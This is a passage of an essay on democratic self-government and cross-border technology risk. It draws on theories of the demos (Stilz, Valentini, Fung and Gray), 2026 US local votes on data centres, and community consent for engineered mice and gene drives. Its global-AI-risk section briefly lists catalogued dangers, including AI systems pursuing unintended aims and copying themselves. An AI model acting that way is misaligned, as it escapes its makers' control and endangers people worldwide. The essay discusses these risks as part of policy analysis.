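# Who should decide when a technology changes a community: local self-government and global AI risk

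## What a right to a say means, and why borders make it hard

Self-government means that the members of a town, state or nation make their own binding decisions. Technology has long strained it, because a dam or factory in one place can change life in another. Artificial intelligence adds to the strain. A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose models, which the industry calls frontier models. People use these models in nearly every country, and some of the harms researchers fear from them would cross borders.

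Local opposition to data centres had different results in two townships in the same Michigan county. In August 2026 about 90% of voters in Augusta Township chose to overturn a rezoning that would have let a developer build a large data centre there, according to WEMU's *Augusta Township voters overturn Data Center rezoning* (2026). In Saline Township the board had voted 4–1 against a $16 billion campus for the AI company OpenAI and its partner Oracle. The developer sued, the township settled and construction began anyway, according to Thubron's *Michigan residents voted down a $16 billion Stargate AI data center*. The campus is one of several in a building programme that OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) put at more than $450 billion over three years.

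Augusta's voters could keep a building off their own land. Votes like theirs are now common, and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 local measures in November 2026. But nobody in Augusta or Saline Township has a vote on the models that OpenAI trains or runs, whether in Saline Township or anywhere else. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), an essay on the written principles that the AI company Anthropic gives its models, calls this general problem a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to settle the principles on which AI systems act.

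### The right in law

In international law, self-determination is a people's right to decide its own political status and direction. Two United Nations human rights covenants of 1966, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights, share the same Article 1. Under it, all peoples have the right to self-determination and so may freely settle their political status and "pursue their economic, social and cultural development". They may also dispose of their natural wealth for their own ends, and nobody may deprive a people of its means of subsistence.

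In *General Comment 12* (1984), the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the civil and political covenant, interprets the article as giving states duties to all peoples, including those that depend on another state. Under this reading, states must also not interfere in other states' internal affairs in ways that damage the exercise of the right.

This is less helpful to a resident of Augusta Township than it sounds. The right belongs to peoples, which the article does not define, and an American township is unlikely to qualify. The right protects a people's control over its own affairs but gives it no say in the affairs of others. The duty of non-interference comes closest to covering harm from abroad, but a company selling a chatbot worldwide is not a state interfering in another state's politics. The Committee also did not discuss lawful choices in one country that upend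 life in another.

Enforcement is also weak. According to *Self Determination in Article 1 as Claimable Right*, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights is the only human rights treaty besides the two covenants that proclaims self-determination, and there is little scope for bringing a complaint over it. In 1984, the Committee complained that many of the reports governments were required to submit ignored Article 1 completely or mentioned only election laws.

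### Why philosophers defend it

Anna Stilz (2024), in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, starts from each person's interest in being the author of their own life. Government decisions shape people's lives deeply, but Stilz doubts the usual argument for democracy, that a vote makes the voter a co-author of those decisions. In a worldwide democracy of seven billion people, one vote gives a person no control over the outcome. Similarly, a person at dinner with many friends has more autonomy if she orders her own meal than if the table votes on what she will eat.

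Stilz's account rests on a shared political will, which the members of a group have when they value their joint enterprise and accept its ways of deciding, even when a particular decision goes against them. She gives her own academic department as an example. She often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled the department, even in favour of the candidate she had wanted.

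A vote can violate self-determination if it includes the wrong people. Stilz imagines that the United States had annexed its occupation zone in Germany after 1945 and justified this with a referendum in which Germans and Americans cast equal votes. The American majority would have won the vote, but she argues that the annexation would still have been illegitimate because the Germans had never willingly joined the group that outvoted them. A single worldwide vote on the future of AI would invite the same complaint from the countries that lost.

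In her version of the right, a people may run its own affairs even where its choices affect outsiders, but it may not significantly harm them or threaten their essential rights. Where basic justice for others depends on cooperation, as with climate change and refugees, other peoples may require it to join global institutions. Self-determination would therefore protect a country's decision to release a powerful AI model if the release merely affected people abroad, but not if it seriously endangered them.

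### The boundary problem

The law and Stilz's theory both require some group to hold the right, but it is hard to say who belongs to that group. Philosophers call the question of who should take part in a given decision the boundary problem, and they call the people entitled to take part the demos. Paul Bowman points out in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022) that every democracy, whether a state or a private association, presupposes a demos.

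A vote cannot settle who gets a say, because somebody must first decide who votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy argues that the proposal to let the people choose their own boundaries already assumes an answer to who the people are.

In Bowman's summary, the political theorist David Miller divides the problem into constituency (who may take part), domain (where and to whom the decisions apply) and scope (which matters the body may decide). The three fitted together in Augusta Township, where voters decided on the zoning of the township's own land, which is ordinary township business. When a company releases a frontier model, a few executives or directors make the decision, but its consequences can appear wherever anyone uses the model. There is also no agreed list of the matters they may decide for everyone else. Philosophers have not agreed on a remedy, and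 Miller (2020) found that they did not agree on what the problem was either.

There are three main answers to the question of who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects. In *The All-Affected Principle*, Archon Fung and Sean Gray (2024) trace the idea to the Roman law code of Justinian, which required that what touches all be approved by all, and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, argues that a person without a say in decisions that significantly affect her life is at the mercy of forces she cannot control, and that one country's democratic choice can amount to tyranny for people in a neighboring country.

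Fung and Gray take an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some regions get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Even if the American government worked well and the American people backed him because they stood to gain, Fung and Gray write, the people facing worse storms would still have had no part in the decision.

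In a paper in Bowman's volume, Robert Goodin explains why electorates came to follow territory. People used to deal mostly with those who lived near them, so a local electorate included most of the people its decisions affected. Trade and communication have since broken that link, and Goodin would extend voting rights well beyond existing borders. Dahl had already seen that this reasoning could give people votes in other countries, and he was uneasy about it. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because of what those elections did to his country.

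The all-subjected principle would give a say to everyone whom a decision binds or coerces. Governments fine and imprison people, and in a tradition that Fung and Gray date from Locke and Rousseau, citizens' political rights justify that power. The principle fits existing states fairly well, at least for their residents. But a country whose factories pollute a neighbour does not bind or coerce that neighbour, so the principle gives the neighbour no say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that it misses too many cases for this reason. A company that releases a model in California does not bind or coerce people in Kenya either, however much the model changes their working lives.

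Supporters of the affinity principle hold that people who share a nation or culture should decide together. They argue that people who identify with one another are more willing to make the sacrifices that collective decisions demand, and feel at home with the result. The principle is hard to use for drawing borders because different nations and cultures often live on the same land. Sarah Song, in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, also wants a bounded demos, but one defined by the state. She objects that the affected and coerced versions take too little account of the conditions that democracy needs.

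Even a correct principle would need someone to apply it. Theuns, in *Pluralist Democracy and Non-Ideal Democratic Legitimacy*, objects that officials would have to judge who counts as affected or coerced, and that this judgement would itself be a political act in need of a mandate. The electorate would also change from one issue to the next. Dahl noticed that three people in one city might share a stake in its schools but have different stakes in its zoning. These problems lend some weight to a conservative answer described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is to leave state borders roughly where they are unless serious injustice requires a change, because states, whatever their origins, have better practices for holding power to account than any available alternative.

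### Nozick's rejected suitors

The best-known objection to the all-affected principle comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagines four men proposing marriage to the same woman. Her answer will shape her life, theirs, and the lives of other women who hope to marry one of them. Yet she and the four men obviously shouldn't decide it by a vote. Some ways of affecting other people are, in Nozick's phrase, "within the rights of the affecter".

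According to Laura Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* (2024), defenders typically reply that the principle applies only within the limits set by individual and group rights. For example, a person has the right to choose a spouse, and a university to choose its staff. The people affected get a say only in decisions that such rights leave open.

Stilz thinks this reply concedes nearly everything. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more people than it had students and faculty. If those applicants had been able to vote on admissions, they would presumably have admitted themselves, so Harvard must have a right to choose its students. Likewise, the Navajo Nation may decide which language its elementary schools teach in, even though the choice affects textbook salesmen and English teachers. But if persons, universities and political communities all hold rights of this kind, then those rights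 determine who decides, and whether someone is affected matters little.

Warren replies differently. He counts only effects on two fundamental interests, self-development and self-determination, and would give more say to people with more at stake. He argues that a vote among the suitors would impose an essential life choice on the woman, which violates the equal moral worth that democracy rests on. He also rejects extending the argument from persons to countries, because individuals are the units that matter morally and a state may not use its autonomy at the expense of people outside it. Stilz objects that a man surely has a self-development interest in marrying the woman he loves, so Warren's test would still give the suitors a say.

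She seems right about the suitors, but the example is a poor guide to dangerous technology. A rejected suitor ends up roughly where he started, without a marriage that nobody owed him. A person poisoned by a neighbour's factory ends up much worse off, and the factory's owner had no right to poison them. The word "affected" covers both people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related question of whether a decision affects people only if it moves them from some baseline, or also if they merely miss a possible benefit. Nozick's case is good evidence that missing out does not entitle anyone to a vote, but it leaves open what people may demand when someone else's choice puts them in danger.

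### Who decides, how they decide, and what they decide

Valentini instead proposes splitting this into three questions that apply to any decision: who should make it, how they should make it, and what the right answer is. Suppose a man called Marc wants to give money to charity. Marc should decide, because the money is his. He should consider what different charities aim for and how well they work. Several charities would be good choices, though a corrupt one would not.

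It is less clear who should choose a new lecturer. The whole department might vote, or a committee might decide, with or without outside experts. Valentini finds all of these defensible. A wide vote gives more colleagues a sense of ownership over the choice, while a small committee moves faster and avoids stalemate. Whoever chooses should weigh the candidates' strengths as researchers and teachers and pick the best one. Even if they do this properly, the person they hire may turn out to be a disappointing colleague.

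She then tests whether any of the three principles can settle who decides, and each fails. Job candidates have more at stake in a hire than anyone, yet it would be absurd to let them vote on it. A householder may keep an intruder out by force without consulting him, so coercion does not always create a right to take part. Teachers have authority over pupils who did not help set the exam. Shared culture is at most a sign of the trust and mutual understanding that help democracy function.

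She concludes that no single principle settles who should decide. The answer depends on the values behind the practice, on what is feasible, and on what people had been led to expect. She uses the last two to explain why, as an Italian living in Britain, she minded being excluded from the Brexit referendum more than having no vote for the American president. Democracy is one answer among several, justified where it serves ends such as equality, stability and basic rights. It may not serve them in a deeply divided country without mutual trust.

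Much of this argument rests on everyday examples, such as a flat or a classroom, which may not fully carry over to a state. Accepting the conclusion also makes it harder to identify the proper electorate for a decision about AI, because no formula settles the question and people have to argue about values and practicalities each time. Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, would focus more on the permissible limits of action and less on who makes the decision. This fits Stilz's view that a people may govern itself but may not seriously harm others, though someone still has to set the limits.

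### Spillovers, and consideration without a vote

A spillover is an effect of a decision on people outside the body that made it. Valentini's distinction is useful here because outsiders can have a strong claim on how a body decides without being among those who decide.

Stilz considers factories in Peru whose pollution the wind carries to Bolivia. The two peoples could vote on the matter jointly, but there are about 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians, so if nearly all the Peruvians wanted to protect a national industry, the Bolivians would be outvoted. An international commission that heard both sides and allowed appeals might protect them better, even with no popular vote. Acid rain that began in the United States and fell on Canada raises the same issue, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another remedy, which is for Canada to negotiate for lower emissions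 or compensation. If the negotiation is fair and effective, Canadians have had a say of a kind without needing a vote in American elections.

The *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, would oblige states to consult one another on request about activities that risk significant harm across a border. If the talks fail, the state where the activity takes place may still authorise it, but must take the other state's interests into account. The other state keeps any legal rights it already had but does not get a veto. A UN commentary on an earlier draft limited that draft to harm that comes about through physical consequences, such as a release of poison into a river. Harm from software that people download or use over the internet does not easily fit that description.

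Stilz herself declines to call mere consideration democratic, because a kind monarch may consider every subject's interests while the subjects have no power over what he does. The value of consideration therefore depends largely on what influence people have over the decision. Fung and Gray list forms of influence short of a vote, including a right to speak at a council meeting, union representation, protest, and legal duties on decision-makers to review the effects of what they do. A court that can halt a project, for example, protects outsiders far more than a company's promise to consider their interests.

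Spillovers also affect which level of government should act. Subsidiarity, a rule in the European Union's founding treaty, assigns a matter to the most local body able to deal with it effectively. The condition about effectiveness counts as much as the preference for the local, though people often understand the rule as favouring towns. Augusta Township can deal with a rezoning, but it could do nothing effective about acid rain from another state, so subsidiarity would assign that problem to a larger body. The rule also does not specify who judges effectiveness, and a national government that wants control of a matter will tend to disagree with towns about whether they can handle it.

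### Global AI risk

Global AI risk is the chance of severe AI-caused harm that crosses borders, up to human extinction. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, reproduces descriptions of several such dangers from the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The catalogue's "dangerous capabilities" are those that could let an AI system do mass harm, including weapons development, cyber-offence, manipulation and self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself). The harm might come from malicious people, from a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend, or from a malfunction. The catalogue also covers races in which companies or states rush out unsafe systems to gain an advantage, and the concentration of power among those who control the strongest systems.

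Those descriptions do not mention borders, but borders give little protection against the risks. A trained model is a set of files, which anyone who has them can copy to another country. A company can serve users on every continent from one building. Malicious code will run on any vulnerable machine it reaches, and a virus designed with a model's help would spread as other viruses do. Races also cross borders, since a laboratory that cuts corners gives its rivals abroad a reason to do the same. By contrast, a data centre's traffic and water use mostly affect the people who live near it.

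The three principles give different answers when a decision carries some chance of human extinction. The all-affected principle would give a say to everyone alive, almost none of whom have agreed to bear the risk. The all-subjected principle would give it mainly to people living under the law of whichever state regulates the developer. Under the affinity principle, the developer's own nation would decide, and people elsewhere would have no say.

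A risk may also never lead to harm. If a company releases a dangerous model and no disaster follows, it is unclear whether the release affected a farmer in Bolivia. Fung and Gray describe Goodin as holding that a possible effect is enough to entitle someone to a vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person who had to include everyone possibly affected by her choices could hardly make any, and that a society under the same rule would struggle to develop its own character. This objection is persuasive for small effects but weaker for a risk of mass death, because far fewer decisions carry that risk and the outsiders stand to lose everything.

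Under the principle of subsidiarity, the most local body able to deal with a problem effectively should decide. A country can forbid its own companies to build a dangerous AI system and still be harmed by one that a company builds abroad. When harm can start in many places and reach all of them, the most local effective body may have to be a worldwide one, and no worldwide body now has the power to stop a company from training a model.

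Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle that survives most of these objections. They call it a "tripwire". When a decision damages the important interests of people who had no influence over it, something may be wrong, and it is worth finding out what. Four questions help in finding out, whether a township board took the decision or a national government or a company:

1. Who decided?
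2. Whom did the decision affect?
3. What say did the outsiders have, whether a vote, a hearing, a legal claim or only a promise of consideration?
4. Could the body that decided control the effect?

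## Town and township votes on data centres in the United States

On 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to a complete count by the National Law Review (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures, and the rest were in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin.

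Early press reports gave different totals. The New Republic found only about 33 municipalities that had voted to keep data centres out, because many results were still missing. The Straits Times' *US midterms* (2026) used a consultancy's list of 45 measures, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) cited a list of 47. All three reported only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota.

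Harwood has fewer than a thousand residents, and a $3 billion data centre was already under construction there when residents voted on a measure to require independent reviews and public hearings for large future projects. They rejected it by about 325 to 105, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*. Because the measure covered future projects, rejecting it was not quite the same as voting for a data centre.

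The industry also won a vote in Clarksville, Arkansas, on 1 December. About 65% of the roughly 1,006 voters approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre that the developer Serverfarm had already begun to build, according to the Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The developer must repay the bonds, and it gets a 65% cut in property tax for 30 years. Debra Hobbs, who helped force the vote, thought the company's spending in the town, including $150,000 for the local schools, had won people over. The New Republic expected another vote in North Dakota on 15 December.

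### What the measures do

Ohio's ballots included most of the main types of data centre measure. The results below are unofficial figures from WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

| Type of measure | Example | Vote in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all data centres | Hubbard | 76% |
| Cap on electrical demand | Piqua: 25 megawatts | 67% |
| Public vote on each large project | Grove City: 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day | 54.6% |
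| Reversal of a rezoning | Wilmington: four parcels, more than 500 acres | at least 79% |
| Conditions on tax incentives | Perry: developers must post a bond to back their promises on jobs and tax revenue | 87% |

The cap was the most common approach, usually at 25 megawatts. The National Law Review explains that this limit allows what the public thinks of as a normal data centre but excludes the largest campuses. MultiState (2026), a firm that follows state legislation, notes that developers who want to train or run AI models often need more than 25 megawatts, so the cap heavily affects AI even though it applies to any data centre. Critics call the figure arbitrary and hard to measure. Susan Beehler, who organised a petition for the same cap in Mandan, North Dakota, said in Prairie Public's *Mandan group wants data centers limited to 25 megawatts of power use* (2026) that one reason for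 choosing it was that petitions elsewhere had used it without attracting a big legal challenge.

Other places chose a moratorium, or pause. Voters in Emporia, Kansas, adopted a ten-year moratorium, though the city was still waiting for a court to decide whether the vote was legal, according to Holzman's *The Place Where a Candidate Promising to Do Less on Data Centers*. Most moratoriums are much shorter and come from councils, which can lift them at any time. Denver's lasts a year and Minneapolis's lasts six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Arkansas County’s Data Center Moratorium Failed Over Vote Miscount* (2026).

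Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause on data centres, but the governor vetoed it in April 2026. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities found that Maine was the only state that year to repeal all its tax subsidies for data centres. Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills to cut such subsidies, and eight states passed one.

### Projects that already have permission

A new limit may come too late to stop a project. Under the doctrine of vested rights, a developer with official approval may be able to finish building under the old rules, especially if it has already spent money relying on them.

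About 80% of voters in Trenton, Ohio, approved a 25-megawatt cap on new data centres while the developer Prologis was preparing the site for a 250-megawatt one. The city had issued a zoning certificate in December 2025, months before residents began collecting signatures, and Prologis says it had spent more than $31 million by June. It sued the city nine days after the vote, according to WCPO's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*. Nick Owens, a lawyer for the campaign, argues that Prologis has done only site work. He told WCPO in *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts* that Ohio's courts have not settled when a project of this size gains vested rights.

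The defendant is the city, whose officials had tried to keep the measure off the ballot until the Ohio Supreme Court ordered them to hold the vote. The council had also proposed financial benefits for residents that would take effect only if the measure failed. The residents behind the measure have asked to join the lawsuit because they doubt that the city will defend a rule it campaigned against. They complain in their motion that "the foxes are in the hen house", according to WVXU's *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge* (2026).

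Fighting such a case can be expensive. Urbana, Ohio, voted for a cap of 7.5 megawatts when the developer Thor Equities was already suing the city over earlier restrictions. Thor has offered the city $50 million over the course of construction if the city lets it build. If the city keeps fighting the lawsuit, it could owe more than $100 million in damages, according to WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026).

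State law also affects which questions reach the ballot. Residents of Wilmington, Ohio, drafted stricter zoning rules for data centres, including one that would have let people sue over violations. The Ohio Supreme Court found that the city had no power to create that right and let the county election board keep the whole proposal off the ballot, according to WYSO's *Ohio Supreme Court* (2026). One justice dissented, arguing that courts should judge a measure's legality after voters have passed it.

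In Independence, Missouri, officials refused a public vote on more than $6 billion in tax breaks for a data centre, and a judge agreed with them. Voters then removed two of the councillors who had approved the deal, as KBIA's *After these Independence councilmembers supported an AI data center, voters ousted them* (2026) reported, but the deal stood. The new mayor had signed the petition for a vote but had come to support the data centre, and he promised to hold the company to its contract.

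### Monterey Park, Port Washington and Sunbury

In June 2026, Monterey Park, a Los Angeles suburb of about 60,000 people, became the first American city to ban data centres by public vote. HMC StratCap, an investment firm, had proposed building a data centre less than 500 feet from the nearest home. It would have used three times as much electricity as the whole city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In a first for the country, voters in Monterey Park ban data* (2026). Hundreds of people packed a council meeting in January, and the firm withdrew its proposal in March.

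The council banned data centres itself but also wanted a public vote, because only another public vote can lift a ban passed that way. A later council therefore cannot drop it under pressure from a developer. Councillor Jose Sanchez also said in Broadband Breakfast's *Monterey Park Votes to Permanently Ban Data Centers* (2026) that a vote of the residents would count for more in court than the votes of five councillors. Supporters of the project had pointed to $5–7 million a year in tax revenue, and union members wanted the construction jobs, but nobody ran a formal campaign against the ban. Early counts showed 86% in favour. The official count was 10,321 to 1,362, or 88% in favour, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

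Monterey Park's ban applies only within the city. The City of Industry and Vernon, two industrial cities in the same county with about 300 permanent residents each, want to attract data centres with faster permits and tax incentives. Few of their residents object. The protests come mostly from surrounding neighbourhoods, and the City of Industry borders 16 other cities and unincorporated communities. Amy Wong, who campaigned for the ban, says that people across the region would bear the pollution and higher utility costs of a data centre in the City of Industry. Almost none of them could vote on it. This is a small-scale example of the boundary problem, because a few hundred people are entitled to decide something that may affect many thousands.

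In April 2026, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require a public vote before the city creates a large tax incremental district, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In these districts, a city subsidises roads, sewers and the like to attract development, then recovers the cost from the extra property tax. The rule covers any district with a base value of at least $10 million or project costs above that amount. It would also apply to a large housing scheme, but a data centre developer that paid for its own roads and sewers could presumably build without a public vote.

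Amazon had proposed a $2 billion data centre in Sunbury, Ohio, near Columbus. Residents put forward a charter amendment to bar any data centre with a monthly demand or peak load above 25 megawatts. Amazon's head of public policy answered questions about the project on local television in October, but 79% voted for the cap. Hafeez reports in *Ohio voters pass charter amendments to ban hyper-scale data centers* that the company said afterwards it was disappointed. Amazon still called the project a "potential investment", whereas Prologis had a certificate and a building site when Trenton voted. On the same day, voters in Wilmington, where Amazon had also planned a $4 billion project, reversed rezonings next to a proposed data centre campus.

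Voters in these three places made decisions about land or money that their own city controlled. The companies had no vote but could influence the result in other ways, including campaigning, negotiation and lawsuits. People in the towns where the projects might go next had no say.

### What voters were deciding about

The ballot question in Monterey Park was whether to prohibit data centres in order to protect air quality, drinking water and public health, and to prevent effects on electricity and water rates. The full text, in the City of Monterey Park's *Resolution No. 2026-R5* (2026), defines a data centre by its computers and does not mention AI, so the ban would apply to a film-streaming company's servers as well as an AI developer's. The official argument for the ban, which the mayor and the four other council members signed, does not mention AI either. Yang, Lo and colleagues (2026),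 in *Vote Yes on Measure*, warned of diesel generators, cooling systems that run day and night, and valuable land taken up by buildings with few jobs.

Ohio's voters had similar reasons. WVXU reporter Isabel Nissley found that they worried most about electricity bills, then about noise, pollution, water and officials who kept projects quiet. In Upper Sandusky, nearly 77% voted for a ban. Angela Huffman, an organiser there, told WOWO that she does not oppose artificial intelligence in general.

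Many residents were also angry that nobody had asked them. In Piqua, the city commission approved a $1 billion data centre for Meta by an emergency vote, which let it skip the usual three readings. Voters later recalled three commissioners. In Harwood, construction began 21 days after the data centre was announced, and the mayor had signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer. A local vote is a good remedy for the complaint that residents had no say.

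Polls show broad opposition to data centres, though nearly all ask about construction near the respondent's home. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans were against it, a survey published by the news site Heatmap in August found 75%, and Quinnipiac University found 72% in September. In a Pew survey, six in ten said they would not be comfortable with a new data centre in their area, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Someone could give any of these answers and still use a chatbot every day, or want the country to build more data centres elsewhere.

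Some evidence suggests that AI itself mattered. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and that one investment analyst described the elections as more of a referendum on AI than on President Trump. But the poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so it cannot show which of them voters had in mind. The votes are strong evidence that people do not want very large data centres nearby and want a say before anyone builds them, but weak evidence of what people think about AI and almost no evidence of whether they fear a global catastrophe.

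Developers can address most of the voters' objections. They can pay for their own power supply, install quieter cooling, or build further from houses. The National Law Review advises developers that projects which fund their own infrastructure may fare better with local voters. A company that met all these demands could still train the same AI models in its data centres.

### Where blocked projects go

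Frontier models need large data centres, so local refusals could in principle slow AI development everywhere. Local opposition had not stopped the industry's growth by mid-2026. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield estimated that American data centre capacity under construction rose 48% between December 2025 and June 2026, as reported by CNA (2026). This estimate predates the November votes, so it cannot measure their effect.

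A project called Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed data centres worth $98 billion between March and June 2025, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Of the 17 data centres counted, eight were blocked and nine were delayed, and the delayed ones may still open. Data Center Watch also noted that opposition may have risen partly because companies were proposing more data centres.

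Analysts expect many blocked projects to move. Baron Fung of the research firm Dell'Oro Group told CNA that developers can shift some of their demand to other sites. Some campaigners want this, including Beehler, who hoped that the developer in Mandan would "move on to another area". Harwood's mayor defended signing the confidentiality agreement by saying that the data centre would otherwise almost certainly have gone to the neighbouring city of Fargo and paid Harwood no tax.

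Suppose, for illustration, that towns block 300 megawatts of planned data centre capacity. The net cut is 60 megawatts if developers rebuild 80% of it elsewhere, or 150 if they rebuild only half. Fung did not estimate the real share, which probably varies a good deal because a site needs a grid connection and developers can wait years for one. That wait may also delay projects that do move.

A cut of 60 megawatts would not necessarily make AI safer. A company short of computing power would probably give up its least valuable uses first, and these are unlikely to include training its next frontier model. The danger also depends on what the company trains and how carefully it tests and releases the result. Sunbury's voters can control none of this. They also cannot fully control their power bills, since data centres raise energy costs across Ohio and a resident may pay more because of one in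 another county.

Many refusals could have a larger effect than one. Each refusal leaves developers with fewer alternative sites, so they can build a smaller share of the rejected projects elsewhere, and the remaining sites become more expensive. The National Law Review reports early signs that data centres with approvals and power already in place are becoming more valuable, and expects their owners may be able to charge higher rents.

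The votes may also change policy at higher levels of government. Democrats who campaigned partly on a pause in construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia in November. One research firm estimates that Texas accounts for about a quarter of the American capacity due to open by 2030. A pause across the state would be much harder for developers to work around than the loss of a site in Sunbury, which they could replace fairly easily. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, also supports a conditional statewide pause, and the campaign group Conserve Ohio wants to put a 25-megawatt cap into the state constitution in 2027.

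President Trump has said that communities which refuse data centres will end up "backwards and poor", although a White House proposal would leave siting decisions to local authorities. The Free Press Journal reported that several analysts expected the elections to lead to tighter regulation rather than broad bans.

Local votes will plausibly slow construction and make it more expensive. Their effect on global AI risk is more doubtful. They would affect it only if they caused shortages severe enough to hold back the leading developers, or if politicians who won office by opposing data centres went on to regulate the models themselves, and the local campaigns mostly asked for neither.

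### Whether refusal shifts the burden to poorer places

Critics of local refusals argue that prosperous towns will push data centres into places with less money and political influence. The nearest homes to Monterey Park's proposed site were worth more than $1 million, and its residents could fill a council chamber past midnight. Campaigning also costs money, and Michael Swartz, who led the effort in Harwood, paid for organising and advertising with his own money.

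Data centres are already more likely to be in communities of colour, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities finds that these communities bear a disproportionate share of the effects. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, accuses companies of choosing marginalised and mostly Black communities. These claims are about where data centres are now and do not show that a refusal in one town sent a project to a poorer one, although that is a reasonable fear.

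The usual answer is that poorer places should have the same power to refuse. Developers choose the sites, and a town that accepted an unwanted data centre would not protect other places from the next one. Capital B traces much of the current opposition to Black-led groups in Memphis, Tennessee, that challenged pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It links the November votes to Black environmental activists' long-standing demand for a say in whether polluting facilities come to their communities. In Joliet, Illinois, where Black and Latino residents have long fought pollution from warehouses and trucks, nearly 80% of voters chose to restrict data centres. The group that campaigned in Monterey Park has since begun fighting proposals in the City of Industry.

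A right to refuse a data centre is useful, but it protects a town less when the town badly needs the money. Supporters of the Clarksville data centre expected more than 200 permanent jobs. A councillor in Harwood feared that if the town imposed new reviews, the developer would try to remove its site from the town, along with the tax revenue. Statewide rules would protect such towns better, because a developer could not escape them by moving to the next county. The day after Clarksville's vote, an Arkansas state senator filed a bill that would make data centres pay the full cost of supplying their power.

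## Community consent to engineered animals and climate experiments

Unlike a data centre, engineered animals breed and travel, and particles released high in the atmosphere drift, so the agreement of people at the release site may not cover everyone affected. Researchers faced this problem with mice on two islands off Massachusetts, mosquitoes in Burkina Faso and a balloon in northern Sweden.

### Mice Against Ticks

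Lyme disease is a bacterial infection that people catch from ticks. In eastern North America, many ticks pick up the bacterium by biting white-footed mice. Mice Against Ticks, a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, aims to give wild mice genes for antibodies against the bacterium, so that they and their descendants stop infecting ticks. The researchers hope to do this on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, which have some of the highest rates of Lyme disease in the United States.

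Once engineered mice are released on an island, no resident can opt out of living among them. *Mice Against Ticks* (Buchthal, Evans and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the decision as one of "civic governance rather than informed consent". A patient can refuse a drug without stopping others from taking it, but a household that could veto the mice would decide for the whole island. The researchers compare the project to building infrastructure, which a community approves or rejects as a whole.

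In June 2016 the researchers presented several options to about 30 people at a meeting of Nantucket's Board of Health. The next month they spoke to health officials from the six towns of Martha's Vineyard, and to about 100 residents and visitors at a library there. They had not yet begun any experiments. In a show of hands, most people seemed to want mice that resisted both Lyme disease and ticks. Conversations afterwards suggested that a smaller majority wanted the researchers to use only DNA from white-footed mice, and the researchers adopted this as their aim. The health boards later appointed a steering committee on each island, and each committee included a vocal sceptic, according to *Driving towards ecotechnologies*.

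A show of hands among people who chose to attend a meeting is weak evidence of what an island's residents want. Some attendees were visitors with no local vote. Summer residents and tourists increase the islands' population about tenfold, and they can catch Lyme disease there too, so the all-affected principle would include them although local election law does not. Still, the islanders influenced the design of the mouse before anyone had built it, whereas Harwood's residents had almost no chance to influence their data centre before work on it began.

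The islands are also an easy place to try this. Buchthal and colleagues point to the islands' long tradition of town meetings and their highly educated residents, many of whom probably know someone who can check the science.

No release is imminent. In April 2026, Buchthal, Chory and Hill reported in *Heritable immunization of mice against Lyme disease enables ecological disease prevention* that they had engineered laboratory house mice, a different species from the mice they would release, to make an antibody against the Lyme bacterium. The researchers plan trials on small, mostly uninhabited islands before any release on the two main ones. They would also need approval from local, state and federal regulators and support from residents of both islands, according to MIT Media Lab's *In an effort to curb Lyme disease, scientists hope to release thousands*.

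### How a gene drive crosses borders

An animal normally passes a genetic change to about half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share to nearly 100%, as News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* explains. The change can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it.

The effect builds up quickly. In a population that mates at random, a drive that never fails and does its carriers no harm goes from a share *q* of the relevant chromosomes to 2*q* − *q*² in the next generation. If it starts at 1%, its share roughly doubles each generation at first and passes 90% after eight generations. A harmless change without a drive would stay at around 1%.

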